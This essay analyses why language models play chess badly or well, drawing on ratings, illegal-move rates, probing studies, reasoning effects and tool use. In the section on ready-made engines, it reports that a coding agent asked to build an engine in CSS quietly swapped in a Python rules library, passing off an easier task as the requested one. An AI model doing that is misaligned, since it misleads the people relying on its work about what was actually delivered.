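The list converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2130 FIDE and GPT-6 Astra's to about 1760, using a survey of people who play in both systems. That would make Carbon a strong club player. The conversions are rough and assume that a model does as well against people as against engines. The list's maintainer doubts this assumption and expects human opponents to find and exploit a model's systematic weaknesses.

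Still, the best language models no longer play chess badly on this test. GPT-4 played badly in 2023, and *ChessArena* (2026) still reported that none of its 13 models beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates weak human players. But the list fixes Maia-1100's rating at 1628, well below the ratings of the top four models.

Illegal moves are now rare but still happen. GPT-4's first attempt at a move was illegal about one time in eight, while GPT-6 Astra, when given the current position, makes an illegal move about one time in 200. Anyone who thinks a system with a proper picture of the board would never make an illegal move can still cite these errors.

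Illegal moves can't explain most of the variation in strength, although *ChessBench* attributes the models' low ratings to them rather than to a separate weakness. On the *Lichess Classical* list, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both on high effort, had the same illegal-move rate of 0.3%, but GPT-5.2 was rated 1,106 points lower. GPT-5.2 was weaker mainly because it chose worse legal moves. It may have judged positions poorly, or it may have misread them in ways that didn't lead to illegal moves.

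## How to find out why a model plays badly

A rating and a count of illegal moves don't explain why a model like GPT-5.2 plays badly. A weak move can have at least four causes. The model may lose track of where the pieces are. It may track them correctly but misapply the rules, or get both right and misjudge which side stands better. It may also judge the current position well but miss what happens two moves later. Errors about the board or the rules bear directly on the claim that language models lack world models, but poor judgement doesn't, because human beginners who see the board perfectly have poor judgement too.

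### Tests that separate the causes

Each cause should produce its own pattern of errors, which a tester can look for by changing the model's input or the question it has to answer.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the board | Ask where every piece stands, once after a list of moves and once with the position supplied | The model names pieces that aren't there, and errs less when it gets the position |
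| Not knowing the rules | Supply a plain list of pieces and squares, then ask for legal moves | The model repeats the pieces correctly but gives moves they can't make |
| Judging positions badly | Ask which side is better when there is little to calculate | The board and the moves are right and the verdict is wrong |
| Not looking ahead | Ask for a whole line of play and check it move by move | The first move is sound and later ones fail |

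*ChessQA* tested 15 models on most of these kinds of questions in 2025. The best performer, GPT-5 with reasoning on, answered 97% of the questions about the board and the rules correctly. It chose the engine's evaluation of a position from five options 40% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It scored 77% on short tactical puzzles, according to a post on the Lichess site, *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*. If these scores are taken at face value, GPT-5 knew the board and the rules, calculated fairly well and judged positions badly.

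These scores make the causes look easier to separate than they are. The researchers found that GPT-5's wrong answers included misplaced knights, pieces that didn't exist, and sound analysis followed by the wrong final move. Adding a list of the pieces to the prompts raised overall scores significantly, even though the prompts already contained the position. So some of what had counted as weak tactics was misreading of the board.

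The ability to look ahead is also hard to isolate. Bhaskar and colleagues asked models for the best move and the moves likely to follow it. On positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time, but its whole line did so only 63.0% of the time. This drop doesn't show that the model gets worse as it looks further ahead, because a model that erred in 11% of positions at every step would also get through a four-move line only 63% of the time (0.89^4).

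*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, gives clearer evidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided errors about the current board, but the lines they gave became inconsistent after several moves. Open-weight models mostly made cruder errors, such as putting pieces on the wrong squares. When a model has no board to move pieces on, looking ahead also requires it to track the board, through moves that nobody has played.

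### How the faults arise in a model that writes one token at a time

An engine keeps the board in memory, but a language model has no such store. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the network use information from earlier tokens. To write a move straight away, the network has to work out within those layers which pieces stand where. If it is given a list of moves, it has to account for a long chain of updates, since a knight is on f3 only if it went there and hasn't moved or been captured since. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps the network can carry out in sequence, so it needs shortcuts. A FEN string gives the position directly, but the network has to count squares to read it. In the row `4P3`, for example, the pawn is on the fifth square,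 but the string doesn't label that square e4.

A model can break the rules of chess even if it recites them perfectly. Training teaches it both to describe how pieces move and to write moves, but doesn't force the two to agree. ChatGPT could therefore explain that a queen can't jump over a knight and then make that jump. In notation that names both squares, such as g1f3, the model also picks the piece before it writes the destination. If that piece has no legal move, any destination it writes will be illegal.

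A model that predicts human games shows poorer judgement because it learns to predict bad players as well as good ones. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, measured this effect in a small model he had trained on game records. It won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish's weakest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves. He then found a pattern in the network's internal numbers that distinguished strong players from weak ones, and strengthening it raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%. The model still had much of the missing skill, but the random moves had apparently led it to predict a weak player's moves. The same effect may partly explain what happened when Kreinin played weak moves against his chatbot.

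A chess engine looks ahead by trying a move, examining the result, taking the move back and trying another. A network that must answer at once has to fit any such calculation into one pass through its layers, or have learned to recognize the result without calculating.

Training on game records does little to remove the last errors in board tracking. The training penalty for each move is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the move actually played. If a model puts a total probability of *ε* on illegal moves and divides the rest sensibly among the legal ones, the illegal share adds −ln(1 − *ε*), or about *ε* when *ε* is small, to its average penalty. When *ε* is half a percent, perfect legality would lower the penalty by 0.005 per move. Being unable to tell which of two equally likely moves a player chose adds ln 2, or 0.69, so a model can lower its penalty far more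 by guessing people's preferences than by eliminating rare illegal moves.

The records also don't mark which moves are illegal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that predicting the next token of well-played games doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones, since strong players make neither.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a contrived example to show how little a predictor may need to know. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that names a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Legal moves are harder to guess in chess, so a predictor needs a good approximation of the board to cope with the middlegame. Approximate tracking improves its predictions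 a lot, though Kreinin was right that exact tracking adds little.

Writing out its reasoning lets a model work through more sequential steps than it can in a single pass. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can list the pieces, update the list after an imagined move, and reject a candidate move before answering. In *ChessQA*, turning reasoning on raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points, and raised GPT-5's score from 44.0% to 79.3%. But if the model misplaces a piece in its written reasoning, the later steps will build on that error.

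### Strange positions and turned boards

If a model relies on familiar patterns, it should make more errors in positions that lack them. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this with three sets of 500 positions, all supplied as FEN strings. The first set came from well-known openings, the second from ten random moves by each side, and the third from placing both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. On its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of these positions respectively. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

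Pleiss and colleagues argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has absorbed them shouldn't break them more often when the pieces look odd. Their result is good evidence against reliable rule-following at low effort. But it doesn't show whether a model misapplied the rules or misread the board, because scattered pieces also make for an unfamiliar FEN string, and the researchers tried no other way of presenting the position. Random placement can also leave the side to move in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The count of illegal moves also includes answers that weren't valid notation, which made up 14.4% of Claude's replies.

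More reasoning helped in every type of position. The researchers measured how much each move worsened the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Going from minimal to moderate effort cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in known openings and by 65% in randomly placed positions, where it still lost 299 centipawns a move, about the value of a knight. The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because the percentage gain was smaller in the random positions and took more tokens. The absolute figures make that doubtful, since the average loss fell by about 550 centipawns a move in the random positions and about 40 in the openings, and memory can't have contributed much to the improvement in random positions.

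Rotating the board gives a better clue to why a model plays badly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Only pawns are limited to moving in one direction, so apart from castling, the rotation doesn't change who is winning. Six models evaluated 500 pairs of original and rotated positions. Even the most consistent model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. Mirroring positions left to right, which keeps each piece on its row, caused much less inconsistency, and the best model was consistent in 76.0% of those pairs.

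The error messages suggest that the models misread the positions. The models returned errors instead of evaluations for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, nearly always because they classified a legal position as illegal. In 818 cases they reported that one side had more than one king, though each side had exactly one. Five of the six models were answering without reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that first write out the board.

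Inconsistency of this kind doesn't prove that a system lacks a world model. Hu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero gave different evaluations to equivalent positions, even though both engines store the board exactly. Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. The phantom kings are better evidence against the language models than the changed evaluations.

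### Whether the architecture is at fault

Claude blamed the models' architecture for their bad chess in the longer version of the summary it wrote for jonathan. If that were right, transformers should play badly no matter how they are trained.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can play chess well without searching through future moves. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to predict those estimates. During play, ordinary code listed the legal moves, the network scored each one, and the program played the move with the highest score. Without searching any further, it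 reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, few of which began from a position in its training data.

A transformer can judge chess positions very well, and can learn to recognize much of what an engine finds by looking ahead. But this network was given each position and never had to propose a legal move, so the result doesn't show whether it can track a game or follow the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) later tested legality in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer of the same size and found that it consistently chose valid moves in situations very unlike its training data. It was weaker than searching engines at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

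Those networks only play chess. A more puzzling case is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that became known for playing at a rating of about 1800. People dispute that rating because testers measured it mainly in games against chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues measured it at 1755 against bots on Lichess, but the choice of opponents matters a lot, since their own network's two ratings were almost 600 points apart. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier tester had found that it struggled to finish games without illegal moves. GPT-4 and GPT-4o later rated near zero on the *Lichess Classical* list, and chat models didn't catch up until reasoning models arrived.

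The older model had an advantage because it received the game as a standard record and only had to continue it, which is what training on such records teaches a model to do. Chat models usually have to answer a question about a position. Training for conversation may also have made them worse at chess, and these results don't separate the two explanations. Neither explanation involves a flaw in the transformer architecture, which all these models share.

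The best evidence about tracking the board comes from small models that learned from game records alone. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random games of the board game Othello. As Karvonen recounts, they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read each square's state from the network's internal numbers. The probes recovered the board, and when the researchers edited the internal board, the model's moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues later found that even a linear probe, the simplest kind, could read the board if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The method worked poorly on a model trained on about 133,000 human games, which suggested that only artificial data would work.

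Karvonen addressed that doubt by training Chess-GPT on 16 million human games. The larger version had 50 million parameters and learned to predict one character at a time, with no prior training on chess. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time. His probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, or about one wrong square in every four positions, compared with 74.7% accuracy on the same network before training. He then erased a piece from the model's internal board without changing the text. Before the edit, 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, and afterwards 92% were, so the model was evidently using the board that the probes had found.

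A model that makes illegal moves may still keep track of the board. Chess-GPT made occasional illegal moves, yet it had an internal board that could be measured and was slightly faulty. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues from invalid moves in another game that language models don't consult a maintained state, because a system with explicit rules can't make such errors. That is true of a system with explicit rules, but it doesn't rule out a model that maintains an imperfect state.

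The case for partly blaming the architecture is stronger. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to report the complete position after every move, and compared a transformer with recurrent networks, which update a running state at each step. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks did far better. By 18 million, performance on human games had largely levelled off, but the designs still differed on random legal games at about 43 million. Transformers do seem to be worse at exact tracking, though this handicap shrinks with size on ordinary games. These networks were tiny and couldn't write notes. The handicap also can't explain errors when a model is given the position as a FEN string, because there are no moves to track.

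### Legal moves without a coherent map

Even if the board position can be read from inside a network, it may still be a poor basis for anything except the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan and asked whether they had learned the street map. They tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and different continuations after routes to different places. They also replaced some of the model's turns with other valid turns to see whether it could recover from a detour.

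| Routes in training | Valid next turns | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Probes could read the current location from all three models more than 90% of the time, so a model can make legal turns and pass a probe without having a coherent map. This is the best experimental support for the critics, because the system performed almost perfectly until conditions changed slightly.

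The same experiment counts against the architectural explanation, because changing the training data changed the result. Training on random walks produced a much more robust street model. The same happened with Othello, where a transformer trained on championship games failed the tests and one trained on artificial games passed. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa explains that random players show the full range of moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. But even the more robust street model often failed to treat two routes to the same place alike, so a system can cope with many surprises even when its map is imperfect.

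Balogh and Jelasity tested chess models against an adversary that always moved legally but chose whichever move was most likely to draw an illegal reply. All 24 models eventually made an illegal move. For models trained to predict the next token of random games, training on 10 million games instead of 500,000 cut the share of games with an illegal move from 95% to 67% when the opponent moved at random. Against the adversary, the models trained on 10 million games still made an illegal move in 97% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their models the board read by the probes had no causal role in the choice of move, which conflicts with Karvonen's result. Some of the disagreement may arise because they read the board from the last layer, whereas Karvonen found it clearest about three-quarters of the way through the network.

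Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what such models carry over to new tasks. A transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits learned a nonsensical law of gravity when they briefly retrained it to predict forces. Othello models tended to treat boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently. This shortcut is useful for predicting the next move but unsuitable for almost any other question about the board.

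### What Princeton's Queen adds

Queen, a system that Bhaskar and colleagues published in October 2026, joins a chess network to a language model so that it can play and explain its moves. The chess network is Leela, a transformer with 240 million parameters. It processes the board as 64 squares and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The language model is SmolLM3, a general model with 3 billion parameters and little chess training. The researchers inserted new layers between the two that give the language model access to Leela's internal numbers while it writes.

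They trained the connection in stages. With both halves frozen, the new layers learned to answer questions about where pieces stand and how they can move, first in the current position and then after one to eight moves. On new positions, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about where pieces stand, even for future boards, and 96.07% of questions about possible moves on future boards.

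The researchers next trained the system on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, filtered to remove illegal moves and mistakes. That version was rated 1782. In each of seven further rounds, the system explained a position and the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model combined those accounts into a better explanation of the original position. The researchers screened the results with Stockfish and trained the system on those that passed. Its rating rose to 2697, about the level of a median grandmaster on Lichess.

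The researchers also tested a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's output, and it was rated 514. They tested it before the seven rounds of improvement, so it should be compared with the version rated 1782 rather than the one rated 2697. A rating of 514 is evidently the floor for a player that never scores, because another model that lost all 32 of its games got the same rating. Attaching Leela was useless until the language model had learned to interpret its output. A version that kept Leela but skipped the question-and-answer training also got 514, and it avoided a mistake in only 1.3% of tactical puzzles, against 9.7% for the version without Leela.

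The experiment shows that this small language model, with this training, couldn't play chess from a written board but could learn to use the network from the chess engine Leela. It doesn't show a limit on language models in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol rated above 2000 in the same series of games without Leela. Queen's rating doesn't measure unaided chess, because half of the system is Leela's network. Both halves are transformers, so the difference in their chess ability reflects what each one learned.

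### Whether special training counts

Critics can accept all of this and object that nobody doubted a neural network could learn chess from billions of engine evaluations. They want to know whether a language model can form a working picture of a situation it hasn't trained for, and a network built for one game can't show that. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) gives some support to this objection. In it, a model with 25 million parameters that could only do chess puzzles beat recent chess-trained language models on beginner-level puzzles, so a high puzzle score may reflect pattern matching with little understanding of the game.

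The reply is right that transformers can learn to judge positions and track a board, as DeepMind's network and Chess-GPT show. This refutes the claim that the architecture makes such learning impossible. But these systems don't show that general-purpose models acquire such abilities on their own, and the Manhattan and orbit experiments suggest that a model trained on one task often learns shortcuts that fail on another.

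But the reply also weakens the critics' original argument. If success at chess after special training is weak evidence of an ability to model new situations, failure without such training may be equally weak evidence that the ability is missing. Chess is also a poor test of this ability, because every model has been trained on text about it and nobody outside the companies knows how much they have been trained to play it. Unfamiliar games whose rules a player must discover, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test it more directly. Within chess, the closest substitute is to compare ordinary positions with strange ones. The models' high error rates there at low reasoning effort support the critics, but the large gains from more reasoning suggest that part of the ability is present.

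## What changes when the model has a board, notes, code or an engine

A reasoning model already gives itself some help by writing out its working before a move. It may also get a display of the position, a place for notes, a list of legal moves, a computer to run its own programs on, or an existing chess engine. Each of these removes part of the task.

| Help | What the model no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
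|---|---|---|
| The current position | Work out from the moves where the pieces stand | Read the position, apply the rules, choose a move |
| Its own written record | Rebuild the whole position on every turn | Keep the record accurate, apply the rules, choose |
| A list of legal moves | Apply the rules | Choose a good move and copy it correctly |
| A program it writes | Whatever the program does | Write the program and find its mistakes |
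| A ready-made engine | All of the chess | Pass positions and moves back and forth |

### The position and a written record

In the standard test by Kolasani and colleagues, a model can retrieve the board and the legal moves. They also varied what Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini received. These are the scores from 30 games per setting against an opponent that plays random moves.

| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
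|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request (standard) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board in every prompt, legal moves on request | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves in every prompt, board on request | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Both in every prompt, plus earlier moves | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Board on request, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Putting the board in the prompt raised the scores by 5 and 10 points, which could be chance with so few games. The board was available in every setting, so the experiment measures the benefit of not having to request it. With both pieces of information in the prompt, o4-mini gained 23 points, too many to attribute to chance. It had lost games in the standard test partly because it handled the requests badly.

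Adding the earlier moves made no clear difference to either model's score. But the tester supplied those moves and they were always correct, whereas a record kept by the model can contain errors. Updating a record is easier than rebuilding the position from the full list of moves, because an ordinary move changes only two squares. However, an error stays in the record until the model corrects it. If a model makes a mistake in one update out of 200, its record has about a 67% chance (0.995^80) of still being free of errors after 80 updates, enough for a game of 40 moves a side.

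*A Harness for LLM Chess*, a post on Lichess, argues that language models play terribly "mostly because we’re prompting them badly". It describes a system built to give the models memory, structure and enforcement of legal moves, which was then used to have them play one another. Because the system adds all three at once, better play would not show how much the memory contributed.

### People without a board

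A model that gets only the moves is roughly like a blindfold player. *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* summarizes the psychological research on such players. One of the earliest studies found that they remember a game as a sequence of moves rather than as an image of the final position. Later work found that experts recall positions better than novices because they store groups of pieces linked by attack, defence or closeness as single units, and can retrieve larger familiar structures from long-term memory.

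Blindfold skill therefore depends on patterns that take years to learn, so a master's clean blindfold game is a poor guide to what an ordinary player could do. These studies are about memory, and they don't measure how often a club player makes illegal moves with and without a visible board, which a fair comparison would require.

The person and the model would also have to play under the same conditions. A blindfold player has to remember the moves, but a language model can reread them in its input at any time, so the closer human equivalent is someone with a printed list of the moves and no board. If the model may reason at length before answering, the person should also have pencil and paper, and could use them to draw the board.

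When a test supplies the position, the right comparison is a person looking at a board. Such a person does sometimes choose an illegal move, although *ChessBench* assumes this virtually never happens. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, an eye-tracking study, discarded one novice's trial for this reason. One trial can't establish a rate, and the critics are probably right that competent players who can see the board make illegal moves less often than GPT-6 Astra, which makes one in 200. Their comparison is much weaker when the model had only a list of moves and the person could see the board.

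### A list of legal moves

Kolasani and colleagues tested two models without the list of legal moves. Grok 3 Mini scored 25 points lower than it had with the list, and o4-mini scored 13 points higher, though o4-mini's gain could be chance. Grok evidently relied on the list, while o4-mini could work out legal moves from the board well enough to beat an opponent that moved at random.

*ChessBench* reports a much larger effect for Claude Opus, whose share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% with the list. The document attributes its data to the site ChessBench.ai and points to three of its pages, on coherence, Elo and accuracy, but doesn't say where this experiment appears. It also doesn't give the version of Opus, the prompt, the number of positions or the reasoning effort. In jonathan's post, Claude comments that the result was already in his first message to it, so Claude probably didn't invent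 the figure. Neither document gives enough detail for a reader to repeat the experiment.

The starting figure of 8% is very low and doesn't describe leading models in general. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave legal moves 28% of the time even in Pleiss and colleagues' positions with randomly scattered pieces. Claude Fable 5's coherence of 0.764 in *ChessBench* implies that at least 76% of its moves were legal, more than Opus managed when given the list. The 8% must come from an older model, a harsher test or a problem with the answer format.

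Format could also account for much of the improvement, because a list of legal moves shows the model exactly how to write a move. If Opus had been choosing sensible moves but writing them in a notation that the program rejected, the list would have fixed that without supplying any chess knowledge. In Kolasani and colleagues' test, the program couldn't read most of the invalid replies.

A legal-move rate of 73% is also not much of a recovery. If each move independently has a 73% chance of being legal, a player will get through a 40-move game without an illegal move about three times in a million. The result suggests that the list helped this model under some conditions, but it doesn't justify what *ChessBench* calls it, the "decisive test" of whether models keep track of the board.

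### Programs that models write

A model may be able to write the missing legality check itself. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena chess competition. The Google DeepMind researchers had the same model write Python code to decide whether a move is legal. The code played in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and each run stopped if the code made an illegal move or crashed. The model then received a sample of the failures with their error messages and revised the code. The researchers had removed any list of available moves from the game's text, so the code couldn't copy one.

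The code for chess took 64 rounds of revision, among the most of any game. The finished code made only legal moves in new test games, as did the code for the other 144 games and variants. During play, Gemini Flash proposed a move and had to try again if the code found it illegal. Across 16 different two-player games, Flash with its checking code won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. These figures pool all the games, so they don't measure how strong Flash became at chess.

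A model that kept breaking the rules of chess could write a program that followed them. Marcus defines a world model as an internal representation, and the program's representation is outside the network, so the result doesn't refute his claim about what happens inside it. The result does weaken the inference from that claim to failure at work, because an external record can serve the same purpose.

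Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, asked a model to write a complete simulation of each game, including how a move changes the position and when the game ends. They gave it the written rules and records of a few games played with random moves. Each recorded step became a test, and the model revised its code until every test passed or its budget ran out. A conventional search program then used the simulation to look ahead. In nine of ten games, four of them invented for the study, this method did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

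Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that the program is good enough to play with. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the method's advantage on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on randomly played games does not establish that a simulation is good enough for real play. Random games may hardly ever involve a rare rule. In chess, a program could mishandle en passant, the special pawn capture that the FEN string has to allow for, and still pass many tests.

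Models can also write whole chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes the largest such experiment, in which Claude Code and Codex built 34 engines in 17 programming languages between February and April 2026. Both are coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Mathieu Acher, who had forced o3 into illegal moves in 2025, installed missing tools, reported errors and asked for stronger play, but didn't suggest algorithms. The researchers then played the engines against a fixed panel of opponents, and also played the weaker engines against each other.

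| Language of the engine | Agent's own estimate | External rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| Python | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| COBOL (a business language from 1959) | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 |
| Brainfuck (a joke language with eight commands) | 1582 | 1299 ± 94 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| SQL (a database language) | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

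These ratings come from games between engines, so they can't be compared with those on the *Lichess Classical* list. The clearer difference is in legality. Opus 4.6 often made illegal moves in Pleiss and colleagues' unfamiliar positions when it answered without extended reasoning. The engines built in the Claude Code sessions, which ran on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had to play legal chess to get a rating. Building an engine in a common programming language typically took about seven prompts and $40 of computing at the study's standard token price.

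Stronger engines have come from closer collaboration. Hogarth (2026), in the forum thread *Sable 1.6*, describes an engine whose code Claude wrote in about a week while he designed the approach and ran the training and testing. He estimated its rating at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a long-running list of chess engines. Pinto (2026), in the same thread, estimated about 3356, but set the scale using the midpoint of a range found on Google for Stockfish's rating. In *Rexigon chess*, on the same forum, a commenter put an engine built with the older Claude 3.5 at 2400 CCRL and pointed out that it lacked its own method of evaluating positions.

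### A ready-made engine

A model that sends every position to Stockfish and copies the answer will play as well as Stockfish. The result measures the model's ability to relay text rather than its chess ability, though the 73% figure suggests that even copying can fail. Princeton's Queen needed special training to use Leela, but it had to interpret the network's internal numbers rather than read a move in plain notation.

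Agents sometimes use existing chess code without being told to. When Acher asked Codex for an engine in Rust, it wrote the search and the evaluation but imported a library to handle the board and the legal moves. When he asked for one in CSS, a language for styling web pages, its early drafts used CSS to draw the board and a Python chess library to apply the rules. Acher and Jézéquel count both as evasions. Many professional programmers would have done the same in the Rust case, since using a tested library is normally good practice. The CSS case is more worrying for an employer because the agent quietly replaced the task with an easier one.

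### Whether the help should count

Defenders of the models can fairly say that no employer asks a model to work without notes or code. When ChatGPT lost to the Atari in 2025, Hay could only guess that it would have won with code and a notepad. The engines of 2026 support that guess, at least for newer models. A system's performance with the tools it would have on the job is better evidence of whether it can do the job than its performance without them.

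Critics can reply that this help works because people had already formalized chess. The agents checked their rules with a test called perft, which counts the sequences of legal moves from a position to a given depth and compares the total with published values. The total after one move each from the starting position is 400, so a program that gets 399 has a bug. Messy work has no list of legal moves and no published totals to check against. The agents also had Stockfish available as an opponent, and they had evidently learned from what chess programmers have written. One search routine skips captures that can't gain enough, and in all 11 engines where the researchers found this shortcut, its threshold was 900 to 950 centipawns, as in the Chess Programming Wiki. They did not copy code, but their designs came largely from other people.

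The four invented games answer part of this objection, since nobody had written programs for them that the model could have learned from. But the model still had written rules and sample games that showed which moves were legal at every step. Lou and colleagues' model had no such records, but it had a game that reliably rejected illegal moves and could be restarted as often as necessary. A factory or a war can't be restarted, and a mistake in either may go unreported for weeks.

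A model that can run code can make its own notes, board, list of legal moves and even engine, but for these to work, someone or something still has to report every move the opponent plays and supply either the rules or a reliable signal when the model breaks them.

The model also needs a sound measure of success, and the agents were poor at devising one. They could check legality exactly, because the perft totals already existed. To measure strength, they had to design their own matches, and they usually played too few games too quickly. Most of their rating estimates were too high, often by several hundred points, and they used those estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. One agent had stopped work on an engine in C. When the researchers gave it two opponents of known strength to test against, it raised the engine's rating from 1415 to 1798, at a cost of about $30.

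## Whether skill at chess predicts skill at anything else

Hardly anyone wants a language model for its chess. The critics use the game as a proxy for the task people care about because they believe skill at one goes with skill at the other. A proxy can mislead by passing a model that would fail at the job, or by failing a model that would do the job well. The critics' argument requires the second error to be rare. Showing that takes evidence about how chess skill relates to other skills, and the fact that chess is a small task isn't enough.

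### Chess as a measure of intelligence

Researchers treated chess as a test of intelligence long before language models existed. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". John McCarthy called chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence, a phrase he credited to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists learned a great deal about heredity in other species by studying drosophila, a fruit fly that breeds quickly and is inexpensive to keep. Kolasani and colleagues recount that the founders of AI hoped progress in chess would likewise spur progress elsewhere.

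The prediction came true thirty years late, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue relied mainly on examining up to 200 million positions a second with chips built for chess, and it couldn't play draughts or hold a conversation. McCarthy complained that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies to race.

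Deep Blue refuted the idea that a machine that plays chess well must be generally intelligent. Critics of language models make the converse claim, that a generally intelligent machine must play chess well, and neither claim implies the other. Similarly, a surgeon must be able to learn to tie knots, even though many people who tie knots well can't perform surgery. A critic can therefore accept everything about Deep Blue and still treat failure at chess as proof that a model lacks general intelligence. A counterexample to the critics' claim would be a system that does difficult work well but plays chess badly.

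Kolasani and colleagues give a reason to expect such systems to be rare. They think a language model with truly general reasoning ought to excel at any complex reasoning task, including chess. If they are right, models that play better chess should also do better on other tests of reasoning.

Deep Blue succeeded at chess by a method no human player could use, so its success didn't mean what the same success would mean in a person. That is still a reason for caution about language models, whose failure at chess may also mean something different from a person's.

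### Chess ratings and programming scores

Kolasani and colleagues compared the chess ratings they gave language models with the models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The correlation was 0.686, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. The p-value was 0.0888, so if there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 9% of the time.

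Together, those two figures imply only seven data points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.95. The result is compatible with chess skill predicting programming skill almost perfectly or not at all.

The seven points also come from at most four models. The ratings are based on games against the Dragon engine, which only o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini played, so the remaining points must be the same models at other effort settings. More reasoning generally improves both chess and programming. Part of the correlation may therefore show only that longer thinking helps with both, which is of little use to someone choosing between two models.

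Even a perfect correlation would show only how the models rank against each other, not how good they are. According to the same paper, OpenAI's o1 had a rating of 1673 on the programming site Codeforces, better than 89% of competitors, and solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a contest for strong American school students. The best chess rating in the study, the 758 of o1's successor o3, was close to the chess.com average. The researchers take this contrast to show a "striking weakness" in games that unfold over many steps, and in 2025 it was a weakness. But the contrast also shows that a model family could be very good at contest programming and ordinary at chess, which should hardly ever happen if the critics' argument is right.

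### Progress that lifts every score at once

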